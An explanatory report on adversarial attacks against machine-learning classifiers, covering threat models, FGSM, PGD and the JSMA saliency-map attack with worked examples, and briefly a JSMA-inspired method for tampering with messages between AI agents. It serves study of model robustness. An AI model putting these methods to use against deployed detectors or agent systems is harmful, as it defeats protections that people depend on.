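# White-box and black-box attacks on machine-learning models: gradient sensitivity and surrogate transfer

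## What must an attacker know about a classifier to fool it?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters, malware detectors and programs that recognise road signs are all classifiers, and most now learn the task from labelled examples. An attacker can often fool them with a well-chosen change to an input, so slight that a person would still classify the input correctly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces such attacks to 2004 for simple spam filters and to 2013 for deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind modern image recognition.

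The target is the model the attacker wants to fool. A white-box attack uses the target's parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the gradients computed from them. A black-box attack uses neither, but the attacker may still be able to send queries, each consisting of one input and the answer the target returns.

### Two gradients

A classifier is a function from features to class scores. Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe it as follows in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The input x is a list of n features, such as the brightness values of a picture's pixels. The network computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. A final softmax step turns the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, like probabilities. The label C(x) is the class with the largest number. The decision boundary consists of the inputs at which two classes tie for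 the largest number, and the label changes when an input crosses it.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. A common choice is cross-entropy, which for a single input is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. To reduce the loss, the training program computes the training gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and adjusts the weights accordingly.

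An attacker normally has no way to alter the weights of a finished model but does control the input. The useful quantity is then the input gradient: the rate at which the loss, or a class score, changes as each feature changes, with the weights held still. The same procedure, backpropagation, yields both gradients. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, write them side by side for a loss L, weights θ and input x:

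g_θ = ∇_θ L and g_x = ∇_x L

Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters θ against the gradient g_θ, while an attack raises it by moving the input x in the direction of g_x. The training method that Awad and colleagues use computes both gradients in a single backward pass, so the attacker's gradient takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training.

For example, a toy classifier with three features might compute the score 2a − b + 0.5c and answer "yes" when the score is positive and "no" when it is negative. For the input (0.4, 0.5, 0.2), the score is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the answer is "yes". The gradient of the score with respect to the input is the list of weights, (2, −1, 0.5), while the gradient with respect to the weights is the input itself. Lowering a by 0.25 reduces the score by 0.5 to −0.1, which changes the answer to "no". Lowering c by the same amount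 reduces the score by only 0.125, so the answer stays "yes".

A white-box attacker can see how far the score is from zero, which feature moves it most, and in which direction to push that feature. A black-box attacker sees none of this. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defences, notes that the input gradient cannot be computed without the model's parameters. The attacker must therefore estimate the gradient from the target's outputs, search without it, or use the gradient of another model.

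The slopes of real networks, however, vary from one input to the next. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot et al., 2015) shows this on a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two numbers. The network's output hardly changes when either number is near 0. It changes very steeply along a narrow band between the two answers, where two almost identical inputs can get opposite answers. An input gradient is therefore a reliable guide to the effect of a small change in the input, but much less reliable for a large one.

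### What counts as fooling it

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misclassifies it, while a person would still classify it correctly. Published definitions differ slightly, which affects success rates. The formula in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2017) requires the target model's label to change. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) counts every altered image whose label differs from the true one. Under that rule, an image that the target model already misclassified counts as a success unless the experimenters removed it beforehand. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of black-box attacks, notes that the definitions agree if the model classified the original input correctly and the alteration leaves the true class unchanged.

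"Altered" also needs a limit, since an attacker who may change anything can just swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. The limit is the perturbation budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, state it as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the distance between the original and the altered input and ε is the largest distance allowed. Three distances dominate the literature, and each of them favours a different attack on the toy classifier:

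- **L0** is the number of features that change. One is enough here: lower a by slightly more than 0.2.
- **L2** is ordinary straight-line distance. The shortest route to the boundary changes every feature in proportion to its slope, with a down by 0.152, b up by 0.076 and c down by 0.038. Its length is about 0.175, against 0.2 for changing a alone.
- **L-infinity** is the largest change to any single feature. The slopes add up to 3.5 in absolute size, so it suffices to move all three features by slightly more than 0.4/3.5, or 0.114, each in its harmful direction.

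Gradient attacks can look very different because they work within different budgets. JSMA ranks features using a table of derivatives called the Jacobian, then changes a few of them a lot within an L0 budget. FGSM has an L-infinity budget and changes every feature a little.

Wang and colleagues report that image experiments on attacks that transfer between models usually use an L-infinity budget of 16/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. White-box attacks can succeed with much smaller changes. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a large image classifier of the time, mislabel pictures by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change no one can see.

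Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these distances measures what people notice, and outside images the distances can be irrelevant. An altered piece of malware, for example, must still work as malware, however many bytes differ. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-based setting "highly limited" but defend it by arguing that a model that fails there will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. That seems right, but a model that withstands small L-infinity changes may still fail against a sticker or a rotation.

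Attackers also differ in what they want. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, and a targeted attack only with one that the attacker chose in advance. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* divides the goals more finely, into four:

- lowering the model's confidence in its answer;
- causing any misclassification;
- producing some input, perhaps meaningless speckle, that the model puts in a chosen class;
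- turning a particular existing input into a member of a chosen class.

Most later authors use "targeted" to mean the last of these. With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. With a thousand, the difference is large. Wang and colleagues, for example, allow 10 steps for their untargeted attacks and 300 for their targeted ones. The choice of target class also matters, so Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one picked at random.

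NIST's definition of adversarial examples is not quite consistent. Its chapter on these attacks describes them as inputs that the attacker can make the model assign to any class they choose, which is the goal of a targeted attack. The definition in the same document's glossary, like the one used in most of the research, includes inputs that cause any misclassification.

### Five levels of knowledge

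*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* also sorts attackers by what they know, roughly from strongest to weakest:

1. **Training data and architecture.** The attacker has the data, the training algorithm and the finished network, weights included, and can reproduce the whole system.
2. **Architecture.** The attacker has the layers, the activation functions and the weights, but no training data. (In this paper "architecture" covers the weights. Most authors now use the word for the design alone.)
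3. **Training data.** The attacker has data from the same source as the original training set but knows nothing about the network. The natural move is to train some common design on that data and hope that it resembles the target.
4. **Oracle.** The attacker can submit inputs of their own choosing and watch how the output responds, perhaps with a cap on the number or rate of queries. Cryptographers will recognise the chosen-plaintext attack.
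5. **Samples.** The attacker holds a fixed set of inputs and outputs and cannot choose new ones. The authors expected such pairs to be useful only in very large quantities.

The important boundary falls after the second level, because an attacker with the architecture and weights can run the network in private and compute its input gradient at any point. The attack in that paper needs nothing else, and the training data adds little. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights can therefore mount a white-box attack, even if the developer never released the data.

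Below that boundary the ranking is less certain. An attacker who has data but can't query the model knows different things from one who can query it but has no data, and neither knows strictly more. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues later gave a practical reason to reverse the order. The models they had in mind learn from tens of thousands of labelled examples, which are expensive to collect, whereas a paying customer of an online service can routinely send queries.

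NIST uses three categories where the 2015 paper has five levels. White-box attackers have full knowledge of the system, including the training data. Black-box attackers have minimal knowledge or none, though they may have query access. Gray-box attackers are everyone in between. The paper's first level is therefore white-box, and its oracle level is black-box. An attacker with fixed samples fits best under black-box without query access. NIST classes an attacker who has only the training data as gray-box, while Carlini and colleagues treat access to training data as one of several degrees of black-box access.

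An attacker who has a model's weights but not its training data is hard to classify. NIST's general definitions give this as an example of a gray-box attack, but its section on white-box evasion requires only knowledge of the architecture and parameters. This report uses "white-box" in the second sense, which is better for attacks on a finished model because computing the gradient requires the parameters, not the training data.

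Much research assumes that attackers have a model's weights, although few outside attackers have those of a private model. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A model that withstood every white-box attack would also withstand every black-box attack, but the reverse does not hold, because a white-box attacker has extra information and can either use it or ignore it.

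### Scores, labels or nothing

The term "black-box" covers very different situations. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) gives the standard division of query attacks into score-based attacks, which use the scores returned for the classes, and decision-based attacks, which use only the winning label.

In the toy classifier, an attacker who can see the score can find the input gradient with four queries. The first returns the original score, 0.40. Raising a by 0.01 moves the score to 0.42, which reveals a slope of 2, and similar changes to b and c give the other two slopes. If the attacker can see only the answer, all four queries return "yes" and reveal almost nothing. The attacker learns more only when a change is big enough to cross the boundary, such as lowering a by 0.2.

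Suya and colleagues, who reviewed 164 attacks, add a case between the two, in which the service returns scores for only the few most likely classes. They think commercial services are most likely to work this way, yet they found only one earlier attack designed for this case. They built a better one, but it still did worse than an existing attack that uses only labels. Extra information cannot hurt an attacker in principle, so the result probably reflects where researchers have put their effort. It is also a reason for some caution about the common claim, repeated in the *Gradient Confusion* paper, that score-based attacks are stronger.

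Some attackers cannot query the target model before attacking. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who has no access to the victim's scanner. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists this as a separate "no-box" category, in which the attacker has no knowledge of the model and no direct access to it. Most authors classify it as black-box.

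For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Outsiders could usually either query the model and see its outputs or do neither. Grosse and colleagues also concluded that research on black-box attacks often assumes more queries than attackers could make in practice. The survey covered only openly granted access, so models may be more exposed than its results suggest.

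An attacker who cannot compute the target's gradients can use those of a surrogate, a model that the attacker holds and uses in place of the target. In the attack of Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, the attacker first trains a surrogate on the target's answers, then computes adversarial examples on the surrogate, with full knowledge of its parameters, and sends them to the target. (NIST describes the queries in this work as score-based, but the paper states that the attacker sees only labels.) Computing the examples is a white-box attack on the surrogate, though the attacker's goal is to fool the target. MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques defines *Black-Box Transfer* in these terms, with the attacker running white-box optimization on proxy models and relying on the result to transfer to the target.

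An attacker can even skip the first step. Awad and colleagues study attackers who use existing surrogates and send the target no queries while preparing the attack. These attackers carry out only the white-box step, then hope that the target will make the same mistake as the surrogate, even though the two models were trained separately.

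## How does an attacker with the gradients choose which features to change?

The input gradient gives an attacker a slope for every feature, and the best way to use those slopes depends on the perturbation budget. The attack in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) could change every pixel of a picture, but only slightly. The paper contrasts this with another team's attack on face recognition, which used printed glasses and could change only the pixels on the frames, but by a large amount.

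### A small change to every feature

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) with an argument about linear models. Suppose that a classifier's score is a weighted sum of n features, with weights w₁ to wₙ, and that an attacker adds η₁ to the first feature, η₂ to the second and so on. The score then changes by

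w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ

An L-infinity budget lets each η take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others are, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. If the weight is positive, the best choice is ε. If it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the term equals ε times the absolute size of the weight, and the whole score rises by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

The L1 norm, ‖w‖₁, is the sum of the absolute weights. To lower the score, an attacker moves each feature in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. The toy classifier with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 has an L1 norm of 3.5, so moving each feature by about 0.114 was enough to cancel a score of 0.4.

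If the average weight has size m, the gain across n features is εmn, so it grows with the number of features even though no single feature moves by more than ε. For example, if the average weight has size 0.1 and each feature changes by 0.01, the score moves by about 0.8 for a small picture of a digit with 784 pixels. For a 224-by-224 photograph, which has 150,528 colour values, it moves by about 150, provided the weights don't shrink as the input grows.

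Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because most of its effects cancel. If n weights all have size m and the attacker picks the sign of each feature's change at random, the score typically changes by about εm√n. Following the signs of the weights changes it by εmn, which is √n times as much, or 28 times for 784 features.

A neural network isn't linear, but an attacker can treat its loss as linear close to a given input. The slopes of the loss then play the part of the weights, which gives the FGSM formula:

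x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here y is the correct class, so the step raises the loss on the correct answer. For a targeted attack, y is the wrong class the attacker has chosen, and the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it. Either version needs only one run of backpropagation.

FGSM moves every feature with a non-zero slope by the full ε, so it doesn't have to choose among them. A pixel with a slope of 0.001 moves as far as one with a slope of 5. This works under an L-infinity budget because moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move. It is very poorly suited to an L0 budget, which counts every altered pixel.

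For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM gives the most damaging change that the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digits in 28-by-28-pixel pictures. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original pictures and 99% on the altered ones. They also attacked models with more classes, including two deep networks of a type called maxout:

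| Model | Pictures | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so it is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because MNIST pictures are almost pure black and white. The CIFAR-10 pictures were preprocessed, so their ε is on a different scale. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, on a larger photograph with an ε of 0.007, which is about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit picture can store.

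Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs little computation, as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this explanation. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and if the explanation were right, an input and its FGSM version should lie on the same piece. The paper found that they lay on different pieces, and that the networks were less linear along the FGSM direction than along random directions.

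That result rules out the strict version of the explanation. A looser version may still be true, because the number of pieces doesn't show how much the slope changes from one piece to the next. FGSM needs only most slopes to keep the same sign over a distance of ε.

### Repeating the step

The gradients may change as the picture changes, so an attacker can take smaller steps and recompute the gradients after each one. Kurakin and colleagues did this with steps of one brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255. After each step they clipped the picture, moving any pixel that differed from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. Their rule of thumb gave 10 steps for an ε of 8 and 20 for an ε of 16.

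They compared this repeated attack with FGSM on Inception v3, using 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. FGSM halved the model's accuracy even at the smallest values of ε, but raising ε barely lowered accuracy further until ε reached 32. Accuracy approached zero only at an ε of 128, where people couldn't recognise the pictures either. The repeated attack did better than FGSM at every ε below 48, with finer changes that left the pictures intact.

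An untargeted attack on ImageNet may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. To produce more interesting mistakes, Kurakin and colleagues also built a targeted version that changes the picture towards the class to which the model gives the lowest probability, so that a dog might be classified as an aeroplane. This version made the model misclassify most pictures even when ε was fairly small.

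Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that the repeated attack is essentially PGD (projected gradient descent), a standard method of constrained optimization. Each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns the input to the nearest point within the budget. For an L-infinity budget the projection is the same clipping as before. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, and may restart from several such points and keep the best result. (NIST describes PGD as minimizing the loss. That fits the targeted version, whereas the formula here raises the loss on the correct class.)

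In their tests on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used an ε of 8 brightness levels and steps of 2. Seven steps could move a pixel 14 levels, so many pixels reached the 8-level limit early. A later step can still move a pixel back from the limit if its slope changes sign, which is impossible with FGSM. Some successful changes even pointed against the gradient at the original picture, so a single step along that gradient could not have found them.

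Repeated steps might still get stuck at a poor local maximum, where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby but much lower than elsewhere within the budget. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended far apart but reached very similar losses. The researchers conjectured, but didn't prove, that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. They allowed that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

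The extra steps matter most against networks that already have some resistance. Mądry and colleagues hardened a CIFAR-10 network by training it on PGD examples. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered pictures, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. Their hardened MNIST network had 95.6% accuracy under FGSM at an ε of 0.3 and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts. For an ordinary MNIST network, FGSM alone cut accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. When the researchers hardened networks with FGSM examples and a large ε, the networks had no resistance to PGD. I think this is the best evidence that one step explores too little of the budget.

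PGD with random restarts is still the standard reference attack for L-infinity budgets, according to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026). Undefended modern models do badly against PGD. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) reports 100-step PGD attacks on CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text. The attacks could change each colour value by at most one level in 255. CLIP's average accuracy over six sets of pictures was 5.9%, 3.2% and 2.9% in three versions of the test.

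### A table of slopes

An attacker with an L0 budget can change only a limited number of features and must choose which ones. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a targeted attack designed to alter as few features as possible.

FGSM and PGD use the gradient of the loss, which has one number per feature. That number blends the effects on all the classes. JSMA keeps the classes apart by using the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every class output Fⱼ with respect to every feature xᵢ:

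J[i, j] = ∂Fⱼ(x) / ∂xᵢ

For a picture of 784 pixels and ten possible digits, the table has 7,840 entries. One entry might show that brightening a pixel near the top raises the output for 7, and another that brightening the same pixel lowers the output for 4.

The attacker computes the table with the chain rule, one layer at a time. A neuron in layer k takes the outputs H of the previous layer, multiplies them by its weights W, adds a constant b and applies an activation function f. Its derivative with respect to feature xᵢ is

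∂Hₖ/∂xᵢ = f′(W·Hₖ₋₁ + b) × (W · ∂Hₖ₋₁/∂xᵢ)

For example, suppose one pixel affects two neurons in one layer, with slopes of 0.2 and −0.1, and a neuron in the next layer gives them weights of 3 and 1. The weighted sum then has a slope of 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the activation function has a slope of 0.25 at that point, the neuron's slope is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The attacker repeats this up to the output layer. The method works for any network without loops whose activation functions have derivatives.

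This forward calculation gives the same derivatives as backpropagation, although the JSMA paper presents it as a departure. Backpropagation needs one pass for each class and a forward calculation needs one for each feature, so with ten classes and 784 pixels, backpropagation usually takes less computation. The main difference from FGSM is that JSMA differentiates each output separately instead of differentiating a single loss.

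The paper's small AND network shows how steep the slopes can get. Its output should be near 1 only when both inputs round to 1. The output is 0.11 at (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43), although the correct answer at both points is 0 because the second input rounds to 0. Increasing that input by 0.06 (the paper gives the step as 0.05) raises the output by 0.84, an average slope of 14. The average slope from (1, 0) to (1, 1) is only about 1.

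An attacker can use the derivatives to find which features are worth changing in a given input, and which inputs are near points where the model's output changes steeply.

### Scoring the features

Suppose the attacker wants the model to answer with class t. For each feature i, let αᵢ be the derivative of the target class's output, and let βᵢ be the sum of the derivatives of all the other classes' outputs. The adversarial saliency map gives the feature this score:

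- S[i] = 0 if αᵢ < 0 or βᵢ > 0
- S[i] = αᵢ × |βᵢ| otherwise

This version is for an attacker who plans to increase features, for example by brightening pixels. The first condition removes features whose increase would lower the target's output, and the second removes those whose increase would raise the sum of the other outputs. Among the remaining features, the product is highest for those that strongly raise the target's output and strongly lower the sum of the others. A feature that strongly raises the target's output but leaves the other outputs unchanged scores zero.

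An attacker who plans to decrease features reverses both conditions. The score is then zero if αᵢ > 0 or βᵢ < 0, and |αᵢ| × βᵢ otherwise. A good pixel to darken is one whose brightness lowers the target's output and raises the others.

Here is the increasing version for four made-up features:

| Feature | Target derivative α | Sum of other derivatives β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.20 |
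| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.06 |

Feature 1 scores highest, followed by feature 4. Feature 2 raises the target class far more than any other feature does, but it scores zero because it also raises the other classes very slightly. Feature 3 lowers the other classes the most, but it also slightly lowers the target class, so its score is zero too.

JSMA avoids this problem by scoring pairs. The attacker adds up the α values of two features, adds up their β values, and applies the same conditions and product to the sums:

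| Pair | Sum of α | Sum of β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.4 | −0.3 | 0.42 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.4 | −1.3 | 0.52 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.48 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.8 | −0.8 | **0.64** |
| 2 and 4 | 1.2 | −0.1 | 0.12 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.2 | −1.1 | 0.22 |

The best pair is the two features that scored zero on their own, because each offsets the small amount by which the other misses a condition. Very few single pixels met both conditions, so the attack searches for pairs.

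The product is only a rule of thumb. Changing features 1 and 2 would widen the gap between the target and the sum of the other outputs by 1.7 per unit of change, slightly more than the winning pair's 1.6. The winning pair has the higher product because it raises the target and lowers the other outputs by more similar amounts.

Larger groups would offer even more ways to compensate, but searching them would take much more computation. A picture with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs and about 80 million groups of three.

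### Why the derivatives come from before the softmax

The scores would be much less useful if the attacker computed them from the model's final probabilities. Those probabilities add up to 1, so any increase for one class is matched by an equal total decrease across the others. This makes β equal to −α for every feature. Any feature that passes the first condition therefore also passes the second, and the score reduces to α². The best pair is always the two features with the largest α, so searching through pairs is unnecessary. The four made-up features could not occur in this case, because α and β don't add up to 0 in any of them.

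JSMA therefore uses the outputs just before the softmax, which don't have to add up to a fixed total. The paper calls this layer, which has one neuron per digit, the last hidden layer. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, identifies its outputs as the logits.

The paper uses logits mainly because the softmax produced extreme derivatives, which made the saliency maps less accurate. Its network typically gave the correct digit a probability of about 0.99 and the others less than one in a million. The softmax scales the slope of each class's probability by that probability, so a target class that starts near zero appears to respond to almost nothing, even when its logit responds strongly.

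### The search

The version of JSMA that the authors ran on MNIST works in rounds:

1. Compute the Jacobian for the current picture.
2. Score every pair of pixels still available and take the best.
3. Change both pixels by a fixed amount, θ.
4. Stop considering any pixel that is now fully black or fully white.
5. Classify the new picture.

The search stops when the model classifies the input as the target class, when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds, or when no pixels are left. The L0 budget sets that limit. In the main experiment, the attacker could alter up to 14.5% of the 784 pixels, which allows 56 rounds of two pixels each, or 112 pixels. The published pseudocode doesn't specify what to do when no pair meets the conditions, so a working program needs another stopping condition for that case.

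Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, so with θ set to +1, every chosen pixel went straight to full brightness and was then removed from the search. In earlier trials, smaller steps made the attack alter more pixels.

The attacker recomputes the Jacobian in every round, so later choices can account for earlier ones. But a changed pixel never returns to its old value, so an early choice that turns out badly remains in the image. Derivatives also describe the effect of tiny changes and may not predict the effect of full-size steps. In the AND network, extrapolating from a slope of 14 would mean that raising an input by 1 raises the output by 14, but the output can't exceed 1.

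### Results on handwritten digits

The first experiment with JSMA attacked a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits, which classified 99.41% of the MNIST test pictures correctly. It used one picture of each digit and set no limit on how many pixels JSMA could change. JSMA made the network read each picture as each of the nine other digits, succeeding in all 90 cases. The easiest case required changing 2 pixels (0.26% of the picture), and the hardest required 108 (13.78%).

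They also started from a completely black picture and aimed for each digit in turn. People can clearly recognise the target digit in the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5. For those classes at least, the saliency map had picked out pixels that belong to the digit, not just pixels that exploit quirks of the network.

The main experiment used 10,000 pictures from each of the training, validation and test sets, with all nine wrong digits as targets for each picture. Of the 270,000 attempts, 97.10% succeeded. The successful examples differed from the originals in an average of 4.02% of their pixels, or about 32 out of 784. Including the failures, which used the whole budget of pixel changes, raised the average to 4.44%. Each example took less than a second to make. The success rates for the three sets were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, so it made little difference whether the network had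 seen a picture in training.

This attack can change an image almost as much as FGSM does, measured by L2 distance. Setting 32 pixels to full brightness moves the image by at most √32, or about 5.7, while FGSM with an ε of 0.25 moves it by up to 0.25 × √784 = 7. FGSM can change all 784 pixels but none by more than 0.25, whereas this attack changes only 32 pixels but can change each by up to 1, so each attack can exceed the other's limit.

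Darkening pixels worked less well than brightening them. With θ set to −1, JSMA again succeeded in all 90 of the small cases, but it succeeded in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts in a larger test. The successful examples changed slightly fewer pixels, 3.62% on average, and the researchers thought them harder for a person to spot. They suggest that darkening pixels removes information, which makes it harder for a network to reach any confident answer, including the one the attacker wants.

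### Easy and hard digits

The attack's success depended heavily on the original digit and the target digit. It was easy to turn a 1, 7 or 9 into another digit, and hard to turn a 0, 2 or 8 into one. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy to reach, while 1 and 7 were very hard. Part of the reason may be that this attack could only add ink, which can turn a 1 into an 8 but not an 8 into a 1.

The paper gives a different explanation, based on tracking the class probabilities during the attacks. The hard cases needed more changes to leave the original class, but once a picture had left it, the remaining distance to the target was about the same for every pair. This fits with the network being more confident about some digits than others.

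To compare pairs of digits more carefully, they defined the hardness of turning digit s into digit t. They ran the attack with nine different budgets, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels. For each budget they recorded the success rate τ and the average share of pixels altered, d. Hardness is the area under the curve of d against τ:

H(s, t) = ∫ d(τ) dτ

In practice they joined neighbouring points with straight lines and added up the areas under them. Suppose that changing an average of 1%, 3% and 5% of the pixels gives success rates of 20%, 60% and 90%. The hardness is then 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.0, in percent of pixels.

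If the attack rarely succeeds for a pair, the curve covers only a short range of success rates and the area is small, which wrongly makes the pair look easy. Hardness is therefore a fair comparison only between pairs with similar success rates.

Computing hardness also means carrying out thousands of attacks. The authors wanted a defender to be able to spot vulnerable inputs beforehand, so they proposed a quicker estimate called adversarial distance. It is the share of features with a score of zero in the first saliency map:

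A(x, t) = 1 − (number of features with S[i] > 0) / (number of features)

A distance near 1 means that few features are useful to change first. The four-feature example has a distance of 0.5, since two of its features have a positive score. The paper's tests of the measure counted pairs of features instead. By that count, the example has a distance of 0, because all six pairs score above zero.

The adversarial distances for pairs of digits, averaged over 1,000 pictures, formed a pattern similar to the hardness values. The paper bases this match on two charts and gives no correlation, so the evidence for the shortcut is fairly weak. The shortcut also counts useful features without regard to how useful each one is. The paper then suggests measuring a whole network's robustness by the smallest adversarial distance over many pictures and targets, so the result depends on the single most exposed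 case.

### Could people still read the digits?

To find out, the authors recruited 349 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw original or altered pictures and answered two questions: is this a digit, and if so, which one? (The three groups in the study add up to 461, so some people presumably took part more than once.)

| Pictures | Recognised as a digit | Correct digit |
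|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels altered | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% of pixels altered | not stated | 71% |

The 14.29% threshold is 112 of 784 pixels, the same as the maximum the main experiment allowed. Nearly all the examples in that experiment should therefore have stayed readable, and most had far fewer pixels changed than the limit.

The study also varied how much each pixel changed. When no pixel changed by more than 0.7, people read the altered digits about as well as the originals. At the full change of 1, in either direction, they were right about 90% of the time. Smaller changes therefore make the digits easier to read, but the attacker has to alter more pixels.

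The paper's conclusion that people "cannot perceive the perturbation" goes further than its evidence. The study asked people to name the digit, not to say whether anyone had tampered with it. A few dozen isolated white dots on a black background are easy to see. A simple program could also detect the changes, because the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in the adversarial examples than in the originals. The paper warns that this test may not work on other kinds of data.

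They also added 18,000 adversarial examples to the training set and attacked the retrained network. Retraining lowered the attack's success rate by only 7.2% and raised the average number of altered pixels by 37.5%.

### Later uses of the Jacobian

JSMA was among the first attacks to change only a few pixels, and researchers still use it. *ARMOR* (2026), a system that combines several attacks to fool detectors of fake images, includes a version of JSMA that changes one or two pixels per round. This version also keeps every change within an L-infinity limit, so a pixel can no longer go from black to white.

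Ranking by derivatives also works for things other than pixels. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) studies attacks on groups of AI agents that send each other messages. Its method, inspired by JSMA, computes the gradient of a loss with respect to each message an agent receives and adds up the absolute values. The attacker tampers with the messages that have the largest totals, and the victim is the agent whose top messages have the largest combined total. The totals also help the attacker choose when to attack. Unlike the original saliency map, this ranking uses only the size of each effect, not its direction.

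## How reliable is the sensitivity ranking, and what improves on it?

JSMA ranks pixels by gradients, which estimate the effect of a tiny change to each pixel, but it then pushes the chosen pixels all the way to black or white. The ranking can therefore be wrong about the full change, even if it is accurate for a small one.

### Where the steepest feature is a bad choice

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score

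f = 2a − 2a² + b + 3cd

The four features a, b, c and d start at 0 and can go up to 1, and the attacker may change only two of them. The starting slopes are 2 for a, 1 for b, and 0 for c and d, so the ranking favours a and b. Setting both to 1 raises the score by only 1, all from b, because the contribution from a rises to 0.5 when a is 0.5 and falls back to 0 when a reaches 1. Setting c and d to 1 instead would raise the score by 3.

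The ranking misjudges a because of curvature, as the slope falls from 2 to −2 while a moves to 1. It misses c and d because they interact, and neither has any effect while the other is 0. JSMA's search over pairs would not find them either, since it adds the features' separate slopes, which sum to 0 for this pair. Choosing features greedily compounds the error. After setting a to 1, an attacker who recomputed the slopes would learn that a had gone too far, but JSMA has already ruled out changing a again and used half the budget.

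Networks also saturate, meaning their outputs go flat. Carlini and Wagner found that the logit of the target class rose almost linearly along a straight line from an original image to an adversarial example. The probability of that class therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and steep later. For one loss based on the final probabilities, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, about half a million times larger. An attacker who starts on the flat part learns very little from the gradient there about how the output changes farther along the line.

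### How large the errors are

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of attacks that change only a few pixels, gives a limit on the error from curvature. It uses the margin m, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. An untargeted attack succeeds when m falls below zero. If the attacker changes the C colour values of one pixel by v, and g is the gradient for that pixel, then

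|Δm − g·v| ≤ λC/2

where λ limits how fast the gradient can change as the pixel changes. For feature a in the example, λ is 4 and C is 1, so the error can be at most 2. The slope predicts a gain of 2 and the true gain is 0, so this is the worst case.

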